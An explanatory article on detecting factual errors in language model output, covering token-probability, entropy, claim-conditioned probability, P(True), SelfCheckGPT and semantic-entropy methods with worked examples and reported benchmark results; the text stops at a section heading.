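# Detecting factual errors in language model output with probabilities and named-entity checks

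## What is a factual error, and what must a detector do?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating this prediction. Its answers are fluent, and many are right. Some contain a factual error, which is a false statement about the world, such as a wrong birth date or a citation to an article that nobody wrote. The false statement usually reads as well as the true ones around it, so a reader who does not already know the answer has little to help them spot the error.

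Researchers have developed two kinds of automatic methods for catching these errors. One computes a score from the model's own output, using either the probabilities the model assigned to its words or the disagreement between several answers to the same question. The other checks each name, date, figure and citation in the text.

Larger models make fewer factual errors, but they still make many. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95–98% of the facts when the prompt contained the original passage up to the missing name. When they answered ordinary questions without intermediate reasoning, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts. The test was strict because a model had to answer four versions of each question correctly, two of which gave the usual answer and asked for the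 usual subject.

### How a model produces text

Models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. At each step the model takes in everything so far, including the user's question, and computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts the next step from the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

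$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where each factor is a token probability, the probability the model gave to the token it produced, given everything before it.

Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, use the example "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates", with invented probabilities of 0.6 for "raise", 0.3 for "cut" and 0.1 for "hold". Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it always writes "raise". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it writes "raise" about six times in ten and "hold" about one time in ten. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares sampling to a dart landing on a line, where each token has a segment as long as its probability. Sampling can therefore produce different answers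 to the same prompt. An unlucky draw also affects the rest of the answer, because every later token depends on it.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides all the scores by the temperature $T$ before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. In the interest-rate example, a temperature of 0.5 changes the three probabilities to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. According to Aboulalaâ, the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google default to 1.0, while DeepSeek reports 0.6 for its web version. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) surveys some newer methods that reset the temperature for each prompt or even each token. Temperature matters for detection because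 it affects, along with the question, how much repeated answers disagree.

Aboulalaâ argues that a token probability of 0.7 is an estimate of how often that token follows such a text, not the model's degree of belief. Training rewards the model for giving high probability to the text in its corpus, and no term in the training objective depends on whether that text is true. The 0.6 for "raise" therefore reflects how sentences about central banks tend to continue, not what the Bank of Canada is planning.

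### Errors about the world, and other things with the same name

Most of the literature uses the word "hallucination", but with several different meanings. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) offers two clearer terms: faithfulness, which is consistency with a given source, such as a document to summarise, and factuality, which is agreement with the real world.

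Hallucinations and factual errors can occur separately. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is true but unfaithful to the document. In another example, a model whose training data stops in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games. By late 2024 this was a factual error, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) has a separate category for details in a summary that are correct but missing from the source document. Good results at detecting departures from a document therefore do not show that a detector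 can find factual errors, even when both tasks are called hallucination detection.

Some factual errors vary from one sample to the next, while others are stable. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model asked to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. They call such an arbitrary wrong answer a confabulation. A confident error is a wrong answer that the model gives high probability or repeats across samples, perhaps because its training text often contained the same misconception. The two look alike to a reader, but a detector can often expose a confabulation by asking the model again, which would only reproduce a confident error.

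### Why names and dates matter so much

A named entity is a specific person, place, organisation, work, date, quantity or citation mentioned in a text. Its entity span is the run of tokens that makes it up. Software has been finding and sorting entities since the 1990s. IEEE's *Named entity recognition* illustrates the task with the sentence "Grace Hopper joined the Harvard Mark I project in 1944", which contains a person, a machine and a date. Removing these three entities leaves "joined the project in", which nobody could check.

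Entities are a good place to look for factual errors. Calderon and colleagues define a fact as a proposition that links two entities. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, add that a false claim typically contains a fabricated or misused entity, and that entities, unlike claims, have clear boundaries in the text.

Counts of factual errors broadly agree that many involve entities, though the best counts come from old models. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, had students mark the errors in 600 responses from ChatGPT and from the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. In 48.3% of the errors, a single entity was wrong and replacing it would have corrected the sentence. Another 14.1% involved things that do not exist. Yeh, Kamachee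 and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, found that named entities in 157 ChatGPT biographies were wrong at nearly twice the rate of other words. *FactNet* (2026) attributes 34% of wrong answers to confusion between entities, 28% to swapped dates and 24% to wrong values, but this is weaker evidence because nearly all the questions asked for an entity, date or value.

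When a model names the wrong entity, it is usually of the same type as the correct one. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 245 false model answers to Japanese knowledge questions. Many of them replaced the correct name with another of the same kind, such as Shinzo Abe with a different former prime minister. Checking whether a sentence makes sense therefore won't help a detector much.

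Some factual errors contain no wrong names. One example in Mishra and colleagues says that Lionel Messi acquired the football club PSG, when PSG acquired Messi. Both names are real and belong in the sentence. Another example denies that Messi ever captained Argentina. Errors like this second one, where the whole statement contradicts the evidence, made up 18.1% of the total, and a detector that only checks whether each name is real would miss them.

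### Scores, thresholds and how to grade a detector

The detectors covered here each combine an uncertainty score with a threshold. The score is any number meant to be higher when an output is more likely to be wrong, and the detector flags an output when its score is above the threshold. A flag is a true positive if the output is wrong and a false positive if it is correct.

Suppose that a detector goes through 1,000 entities, of which 150 are wrong. The counts are invented.

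| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entities | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Correct entities | 85 | 765 | 850 |
| Total | 175 | 825 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are errors (90 of 175, or 51%). Recall is the share of errors that the detector flags (90 of 150, or 60%). The false positive rate is the share of correct items that the detector flags (85 of 850, or 10%).

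Nearly half the flags here are false alarms, even though the false positive rate is only 10%, because correct entities are so much more common than wrong ones. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct entities. If the detector flags 120 of the wrong entities and 255 of the correct ones, recall rises to 80%, the false positive rate triples to 30%, and precision drops to 32%. Flagging every entity would bring recall to 100% and precision to 15%, the share of entities that are wrong.

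Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label errors, and tested it on passages into which they had inserted 904 known mistakes. It found 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%, with a false positive rate of 15.8%. If those rates held on the 1,000 entities in the table, precision would be only about 47%, even with web search.

Since results vary with the threshold, researchers usually compare scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. For example, if two wrong entities score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong entity scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct entity. The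 AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC measures only discrimination, which is how well a score ranks wrong outputs above right ones. It does not reflect how rare errors are, so a detector with a decent AUROC can still have precision like that seen above. It also does not measure calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers, so it does not show whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of error.

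### Where to put the flag

Many experiments use short questions. For example, Farquhar and colleagues ask which European country has fado as its national music. The answer, Portugal, contains a single fact, so one flag for the whole answer is enough.

Longer answers are harder to deal with. In one biography from Yeh and colleagues, the model wrote that a man "was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia". The date is right and the place is wrong. A detector could mark the error at any of several levels:

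- The whole answer. This is of little use for long text. Mishra and colleagues found at least one error in 59.8% of ChatGPT's responses and 70.2% of those from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, so a flawless detector would flag most answers and leave the reader to hunt for the problem.
- The sentence. The flag now condemns the correct date along with the wrong town.
- The claim. Another model splits the sentence into "He was born on March 9, 1941" and "He was born in Ramos Mejia", and the detector judges each separately. It has to wait for the sentence to end, and the rewritten claims no longer line up with the original tokens.
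- The entity. The flag falls on "Ramos Mejia" and can appear as soon as the name does.
- The token. In "born in 2002", as Obeso and colleagues point out, perhaps only the final "02" is wrong.

Finer flags are more useful to a reader, but testing them requires equally fine labels. For *HalluTruthQA-4K*, a 2026 collection of Arabic answers from a 9-billion-parameter model, annotators labelled spans of text because one answer might contain both a wrong entity and a made-up source. Converting scores from one level to another also requires a choice of method. Yeh and colleagues average the token scores across an entity, whereas Obeso and colleagues take the highest. In the "2002" example, an average could hide the one token that reveals the error. A detector's results at one level are therefore poor evidence of how well it works at another.

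### The assumption behind uncertainty scores

Scores based on token probabilities or repeated answers rely on the assumption that a model tends to be less certain where it is wrong. This is reasonable because a model should put most of its probability on one continuation when its training text states a fact often and consistently. If the text barely mentions the fact, the model may give similar probabilities to many names of the right type, so its repeated answers differ.

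But this is only a tendency, which the training objective does not guarantee. Popular misconceptions also appear often and consistently in text. Pesaranghader and Li describe a model's uncertainty as one of the simplest and most powerful cues to error, but warn that entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread, fails completely when the model is confidently wrong. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) object that the link between uncertainty and hallucination is "often taken for granted", and note that the scores were not specifically designed to detect hallucinations. Looking a name up in an outside source avoids this assumption, but works only if the source has the answer.

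## How do token probabilities show uncertainty?

The simplest uncertainty score comes from a single token. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token it produced, the token's negative log-likelihood is $-\log p$. With natural logarithms this is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.11 for 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 2.30 for 0.1. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the negative log-likelihood of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the sum over its $T$ tokens:

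$$\text{NLL}(y)=-\log P(y\mid x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the answer before position $t$. $P(y\mid x)$ is the sequence probability, the product of all the token probabilities. A high negative log-likelihood means that the model gave its own answer a low probability.

### The problem of length

Every extra token multiplies the sequence probability by a number below one. As *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) points out, the probability therefore shrinks exponentially with length, and long answers look doubtful simply because they are long. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives the length-normalised likelihood. Perplexity is its inverse:

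$$\tilde P(y\mid x)=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)^{1/T}\qquad \text{PPL}(y)=\frac{1}{\tilde P(y\mid x)}=\exp\Big(\frac{\text{NLL}(y)}{T}\Big)$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Three invented answers show the effect of normalising.

| Token probabilities | Sequence probability | Length-normalised likelihood | Perplexity |
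|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens: three at 0.9, one at 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 1.62 |
| 20 tokens: all at 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 20 tokens: nineteen at 0.9, one at 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 1.20 |

Sequence probability ranks the steady 20-token answer as slightly more doubtful than the short answer with a weak token. Normalising corrects this, but it also makes the last answer look much safer than the first, although both contain the same weak token, which could be a wrong birth year.

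Whether normalising for length helps depends on the task. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) found that it improved results on machine translation and speech recognition, with one exception. The exception probably arose because the models failed to copy a single token in some long sentences, and averaging hides that signal. On mathematics problems, *TokUR* (2025) found that length alone was a competitive predictor of wrong answers, and that normalising, which removes this information, lowered the AUROC of log-likelihood.

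Normalising by length also has two theoretical drawbacks. *Semantic Uncertainty* observes that it amounts to assuming that long and short answers are equally uncertain on average. *MARS* (2024) notes that normalised likelihoods no longer form a true probability distribution, so a value of 0.83 shouldn't be read as an 83% probability.

Another option is to take the lowest token probability in the answer, which would be 0.2 for both of the answers with a low-probability token. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this method. In the earlier "2002" example, it would keep the low probability of "02" from being hidden by averaging.

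### Entropy

Token probability ignores how the model distributed the rest of its probability. Token entropy takes in every token $v$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal V$:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}P(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log P(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.40 to the name it produces. The entropy is 0.67 if a single alternative has the other 0.60, but 3.13 if sixty alternatives have 0.01 each, even though the token probability is the same in both cases.

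To score a longer passage, researchers take the mean or maximum of its token entropies. In preliminary tests for *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) found that the maximum worked noticeably better than the mean for judging individual claims.

### Why a low probability is ambiguous

Suppose a model has written "She was born in" and gives these probabilities to the next word: Leeds 0.40, York 0.25, Hull 0.15 and "the" 0.20, as in "the north of England". The program picks Leeds, which has a probability of only 0.40. The entropy is 1.32, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four alternatives. Both numbers suggest that the model is very uncertain about the birthplace.

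Some of that doubt is about how to describe the birthplace rather than which city it is. The 0.20 for "the" reflects the chance that the sentence will name a region instead of a city, such as "the north of England", which includes all three cities.

Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that can spread a model's probability across several tokens. The first is about what to mention next, such as the year someone graduated or the subject they studied. The second is about wording, such as "art" or "painting". The third is about which fact is true, for example whether the person studied painting, acting or sculpture. Only the third kind is a sign of factual error, but likelihood, perplexity and entropy mix all three.

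### Claim-Conditioned Probability

Fadeeva and colleagues designed Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP) to isolate the uncertainty about the fact. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the text into short claims, and a program matches each claim to the words of the original text.
2. For each word $x_j$, the program takes the model's ten most probable options at that position, including the word itself, and substitutes each one in turn.
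3. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral to another, compares each new version with the original.
4. The program keeps the options that entail the original (the set $E$, which have the same meaning) and those that contradict it (the set $C$, which are rival facts). It drops the neutral ones as a different kind of claim.
5. It divides the probability of the options with the same meaning by the probability of all the options it kept:

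$$\text{CCP}(x_j)=\frac{\sum_{k\in E}P(x_j^k\mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k\in E\cup C}P(x_j^k\mid x_{<j})}$$

Here $x_j^k$ is the $k$-th option for the word, and $x_{<j}$ is the text before it. The uncertainty score for a claim is one minus the product of the CCP values of its words. Function words such as "in" get a CCP of 1, so they don't affect the score.

In the birthplace example, York and Hull contradict Leeds, while "She was born in the" is neutral. The plain likelihood of Leeds is 0.40, and its CCP is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.40/0.80 = 0.50.

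CCP never lowers a word's probability, because it adds synonyms to the numerator and removes unrelated options from the denominator. The increase matters because it is larger for some words than for others. If "the" had taken all of the remaining 0.60, the plain likelihood of Leeds would still be 0.40, but its CCP would be 1 because no other city would have any probability.

Fadeeva and colleagues first tested CCP on models that are now old. They used the models to generate biographies of 100 famous people and labelled the English claims with FActScore, a tool that checks claims against Wikipedia. CCP outperformed sequence probability on every model, with AUROCs of 0.66 against 0.59 for Mistral 7B, 0.66 against 0.60 for Vicuna 13B, 0.71 against 0.64 for Jais 13B, and 0.58 against 0.54 for GPT-3.5-turbo. However, a detector with an AUROC of 0.66 still ranks about a third of the pairs of wrong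 and right claims in the wrong order.

CCP scored 0.78 on 100 hand-checked claims from Vicuna 13B, compared with 0.72 for FActScore. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores can compete with tools that consult an outside source. That seems premature. The share of wrong claims ranged from 6% to 29% across their datasets, so the 100 claims probably included too few errors to show which method is better.

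### Shifting Attention to Relevance

While CCP changes which alternatives count, *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method of the same name (SAR) that changes which words of the answer count. In the answer "density of an object", "density" carries nearly all the meaning, but "of" can contribute more to the negative log-likelihood. Duan and colleagues found that most tokens in answers from OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, had little relevance, but these tokens together accounted for most of the measured uncertainty.

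SAR has a token part and a sentence part. The token part, TokenSAR, deletes each token $z_i$ from the answer $s$ and uses a separate model to measure the similarity $g$, from 0 to 1, between the texts with and without it. A large change in meaning gives the token a high relevance $R_i$. The program rescales the relevances to add up to one and uses them as weights:

$$R_i=1-|g(s,\,s\setminus z_i)|\qquad \text{TokenSAR}(s)=\sum_i\frac{R_i}{\sum_n R_n}\big(-\log P(z_i\mid x,s_{<i})\big)$$

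Both texts that the model compares also include the prompt $x$. If every token were equally relevant, TokenSAR would equal the logarithm of perplexity.

The sentence part, SentSAR, needs several sampled answers $s_1,\dots,s_K$ to the same question. It raises the probability of each answer according to how similar the other answers are to it:

$$\text{SentSAR}=\frac1K\sum_{j}-\log\Big(P(s_j\mid x)+\frac1c\sum_{k\neq j}g(s_j,s_k)\,P(s_k\mid x)\Big)$$

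Duan and colleagues set the constant $c$ to 0.001, which multiplies the similarity term by a thousand, so agreement with the other answers usually outweighs the answer's own probability. The full SAR score uses the same formula but replaces each $P(s)$ with $e^{-\text{TokenSAR}(s)}$.

In the original tests, four chat models of 13 to 33 billion parameters answered general-knowledge and science questions, with five samples per question. The average AUROC was 0.675 for plain negative log-likelihood, 0.644 for the length-normalised version, 0.678 for TokenSAR, 0.727 for SentSAR and 0.724 for the full method. The relevance weights barely improved on plain negative log-likelihood, and nearly all the gain came from comparing several answers. Duan and colleagues also graded answers by their overlap with a reference wording, which is a crude test of whether an answer is true.

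SAR would not help much with the birthplace example. It would give "Leeds" a large weight, but it would still use the probability of 0.40, which partly reflects doubt about whether to name a region.

### A more recent comparison

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse et al., 2026) compared these methods on 16 open models in English, French, German and Spanish, using 9,359 claims from human-labelled texts. CCP still had the best AUROC, ahead of SAR, likelihood and entropy.

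CCP was slow, however. Settings that performed well increased text generation time by 46% on a graphics processor and by up to 369% on an ordinary processor. Fadeeva and colleagues had reported an overhead of only 8%, but that figure was for one 7-billion-parameter model and excluded the step of splitting text into claims.

Dentan and colleagues propose Kernel Token Contradiction (KTC), which reduces computation by replacing the NLI model with word counts from Wikipedia. Two tokens that often have the same neighbours, such as "699" and "499" in a price, can usually replace each other, and KTC treats them as contradictory. "An" and "the" have different neighbours, so KTC treats them as compatible. It then computes a form of entropy that accounts for these relations. If all the options contradict each other, the result equals ordinary token entropy over those options, and it falls towards zero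 as they become more compatible.

KTC added 5.6% to the generation time. When the threshold was strict enough to catch at most 20% of the errors, its average precision was 78%, against 69% for CCP. It still missed at least 80% of the errors at that threshold, which limits its use as a safeguard. Dentan and colleagues chose KTC's best settings on the same claims, which favours it somewhat, but KTC kept its advantage in speed and accuracy on 19,884 further claims without retuning.

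### Asking the model whether its answer is true

P(True) measures a model's confidence in an answer by the probability of a single token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigned to "(A)". Because there are only two sensible replies, this probability does not depend on how many ways the original answer could be phrased.

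They tested models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty examples helped mostly with calibration and less with separating right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, considerably on short answers but less on long ones. For the third president of the United States, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, followed by the question of whether Monroe is correct.

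Larger models were better at judging their own answers. That may explain why P(True) performed poorly on biographies in the tests by Fadeeva and colleagues. Its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.61 for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and for GPT-3.5-turbo. Their setup also lacked the list of sampled answers.

Models also judge their own answers less accurately than answers written by people. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that this is either because a model's own answers fall close to the line between those it would accept and those it would reject, or because the model is overconfident about them. P(True) also requires running the model a second time for each answer or claim.

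### Combining several features

Researchers can train a small classifier on many probabilities at once instead of choosing one formula. In *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024) trained one on the full distribution for the first token of an answer. When Falcon 40B wrongly named Robert the Bruce as the guardian of Scotland in 1297, its distribution was much flatter than when it correctly placed the town of Sliema in Malta. So there is some sign of an error before the model has produced any of the answer. Classifiers that used the model's internal attention scores did slightly better, with an AUROC of up to 0.81.

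Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, trained classifiers on just four numbers:

- the lowest token probability
- the average token probability
- the largest gap between the most probable token and the one in the text
- the smallest gap between the most and least probable tokens in the vocabulary

The probabilities came from running the text through a model, often a different one from the model that wrote it. With probabilities from BART, a small older model, accuracy on the question-answering part of the HaluEval benchmark was 95%, compared with 63% when ChatGPT was prompted to spot the wrong answers.

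This result is less impressive than it looks, because accuracy was 96% when the reader was given only the answer, without the question. The benchmark pairs each right answer with a deliberately written wrong one, so the classifier had probably learned to recognise how the wrong answers were written. On the benchmark's dialogue task, accuracy was only 58–66% across the various readers.

A 2026 method uses the distribution of entropies across the whole answer. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, start by collecting the token entropies from answers that a judge has marked as correct. From these they build a function $\hat F_0(z)$, the share of tokens with an entropy of $z$ or less. For a new answer, they look up its mean entropy $\bar h$ and its maximum entropy $h_{\max}$ and combine the two in a Calibrated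 Entropy Score:

$$\text{CES}=\sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\,\hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

If the mean token entropy is higher than 70% of the reference entropies and the maximum is higher than 98% of them, the score is $\sqrt{0.70\times0.98}$, or about 0.83. Including the maximum lets one very uncertain token raise the score, whereas perplexity would dilute its effect by averaging over all the tokens.

The tests covered eight question sets and ten models, six of them open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and four from OpenAI. In all 80 combinations, the entropies from right and wrong answers had differently shaped distributions, even after the difference in means was subtracted. Despite this, the new score was only slightly better than perplexity at detecting wrong answers. Averaged over the eight question sets, its AUROC was 0.665 with Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.660 for perplexity, and 0.678 with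 GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.674. The reference entropies also came from the same 500 answers used in the test.

The score is also less effective on answers shorter than ten tokens, which is a serious drawback for names and dates because they are rarely that long.

### Who can get the probabilities?

Anyone who runs an open model can read all of its token probabilities, but access to a commercial model's probabilities depends on the provider. According to Fadeeva and colleagues, OpenAI's interface returned at most five alternatives per token in 2024. Villani and colleagues obtained probabilities from GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, and GPT-4o-mini for their 2026 tests, but add that some providers don't return any. All four models are older than GPT-5, so the tests don't show which of the newest commercial models return probabilities in late 2026. Developers have to check the documentation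 for the specific model.

A short list of alternative tokens can still indicate uncertainty, but less accurately. Entropy over five alternatives ignores the probability of all other tokens. For CCP, reducing the number of alternatives from ten to five lowered AUROC by 0.02.

If an interface doesn't return token probabilities, a second, open model can process the finished text and compute its own, as in the experiments by Quevedo and colleagues. But these probabilities measure the second model's uncertainty rather than that of the model that wrote the text. Fadeeva and colleagues object to this substitution because the text may differ greatly from what the second model would have written. A weaker second model could easily give a low probability to an obscure fact that the stronger model got right.

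### When the model reasons first

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, which changes what the probability of the answer means. Without reasoning, it is $P(a\mid x)$, the probability of answer $a$ given the question $x$. After a reasoning passage $r$, it becomes $P(a\mid x,r)$. If the passage concludes that the length is 3 inches, the model only has to repeat this, and the answer gets a probability close to 1 whether or not it is right.

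*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) reports this effect in open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters that answer questions about images. In one example, the correct length was 2 inches. The model answered 3 both with and without reasoning, but its confidence in the wrong answer rose as the reasoning converged on it. Across the experiments, reasoning usually made the models more accurate, but it made sequence probability, perplexity and mean token entropy worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. For one model, this decline was larger in the version trained to reason than in the ordinary version prompted to reason.

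The length of the reasoning does not explain this, since confidence was lower on average in longer passages. Images may make the problem worse, because a doubtful reading of a picture can become a firm statement in the reasoning. But the mechanism does not require an image, so it probably affects questions about names and dates too.

Another way to estimate confidence is to average the token probabilities over the whole reasoning passage. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probability is Not Enough*, using mathematics problems and eight open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The resulting confidence differed from the share of correct answers by 33 to 42 percentage points on average, depending on the formula.

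One method multiplies the probabilities of only the tokens most connected to the answer. Replacing these probabilities with a single constant generally improved calibration, so the useful information apparently came from the number of tokens selected, and little came from the probabilities themselves.

Li and colleagues therefore propose counting the tokens at which two models make strongly different predictions. Confidence is 0.95 when there are none and falls linearly to 0.05 when there are ten or more. This reduced the average gap to 13 points. Whether the method would work for factual errors is less clear, since the models may disagree at only one token when a birthplace is wrong.

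The doubt that reasoning hides does not disappear. The probability of an answer before any reasoning is an average over all the passages the model might write:

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r)$$

When a model reasons before answering, each passage of reasoning may make its own conclusion nearly certain, even if different passages lead to different conclusions. One run shows only one passage, but several runs can reveal the disagreement. This fits the results of Welch and colleagues, who sampled ten answers per question and measured how many agreed with the majority. This score stayed reliable, and often improved, when the models reasoned first.

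## What does disagreement between repeated answers show?

Sampling methods query a model several times with the same question and use disagreement between the answers as a sign of error, since facts the model has learned tend to recur while guesses vary. Most of them need only the text of the answers, so they also work with commercial models that don't return token probabilities.

### SelfCheckGPT

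Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied this idea to whole passages. A model will nearly always continue "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer", they point out, but it could continue "John Smith is a" in many ways. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes a main response at temperature 0.
2. It writes 20 more responses to the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. A program compares each sentence of the main response with these samples.
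4. The sentence gets a score, usually between 0 (the samples agree with it) and 1 (they don't).

They tried five ways of making the comparison:

- BERTScore, a measure of similarity between sentences, finds the closest match in each sample. The score is one minus the average similarity.
- Question answering turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions, answers them from the main response and from each sample, and measures how often the answers differ.
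- Word counting looks for the word in the sentence that is rarest across all the responses.
- An NLI model estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence.
- Prompting asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, with 0 for yes and 1 for no.

For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent. Guessing scores 73% on inaccurate sentences because 73% of the sentences contained an error.

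| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's mean negative log-likelihood | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-3's highest negative log-likelihood | 87.5 | 50.5 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 |
| Word counting | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| NLI | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| Prompting | 93.4 | 67.1 |

A score of 93% is less impressive when nearly three quarters of the sentences are wrong. In a harder test, the methods had to find the entirely wrong sentences in passages that GPT-3 had not wholly invented. Guessing scored 30%, GPT-3's mean negative log-likelihood 39%, NLI 45% and prompting 53%. Prompting scored 65% when it compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples.

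Word counting did surprisingly well for such a crude method. It essentially flags a sentence when one of its words, such as a birthplace, hardly appears in the other samples. Prompting takes far more computation. Checking one passage requires about 160 extra calls to a language model, given 20 samples and an average of eight sentences per passage. Manakul and colleagues suggest NLI as the most practical compromise.

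### Semantic entropy

Suppose a model is asked ten times for a person's birthplace and answers "Leeds" three times, "Leeds, England" three times, "York" three times and "Hull" once. If a program treats each string as a separate answer, the entropy is 1.31. But the first two strings name the same place, so the answers split six, three and one, which gives an entropy of 0.90. This second figure is the semantic entropy, which is calculated over groups of answers that mean the same thing.

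*Semantic Uncertainty* introduced the method in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* the following year. It has four steps:

1. Sample $M$ answers to the question $x$.
2. Compare each answer with one member of every existing group. If an NLI model judges that each of the two entails the other, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Add up the sequence probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to one. If the probabilities are unavailable, use each group's share of the samples instead.
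4. Compute the entropy over the groups $c$:

$$\text{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\log P(c\mid x)\qquad P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x)$$

The NLI model receives the question along with the two answers. "Paris" isn't a statement by itself, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris". Farquhar and colleagues call the version that counts samples discrete semantic entropy and found that it performed about as well as the version that uses probabilities.

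With ten samples, the discrete score ranges from 0, when all the answers mean the same thing, to 2.30, when each means something different. If all ten answers are "Leeds", the score is 0 even if the person was born elsewhere.

In the first tests, *Semantic Uncertainty* used OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and took ten samples for each trivia question. The samples had an average of 3.9 different meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, but simply counting the meanings gave 0.79.

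In the broader *Nature* study, Farquhar and colleagues tested six open chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and arithmetic word problems. Some questions normally come with a passage that contains the answer, but the researchers left the passages out because the models made too few mistakes with them. They sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1, plus one at low temperature that GPT-4 graded against the reference answer.

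Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. These figures count every wrong answer, including those the model repeats, so semantic entropy is probably better than this at detecting confabulations alone.

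### Counting meanings with a graph

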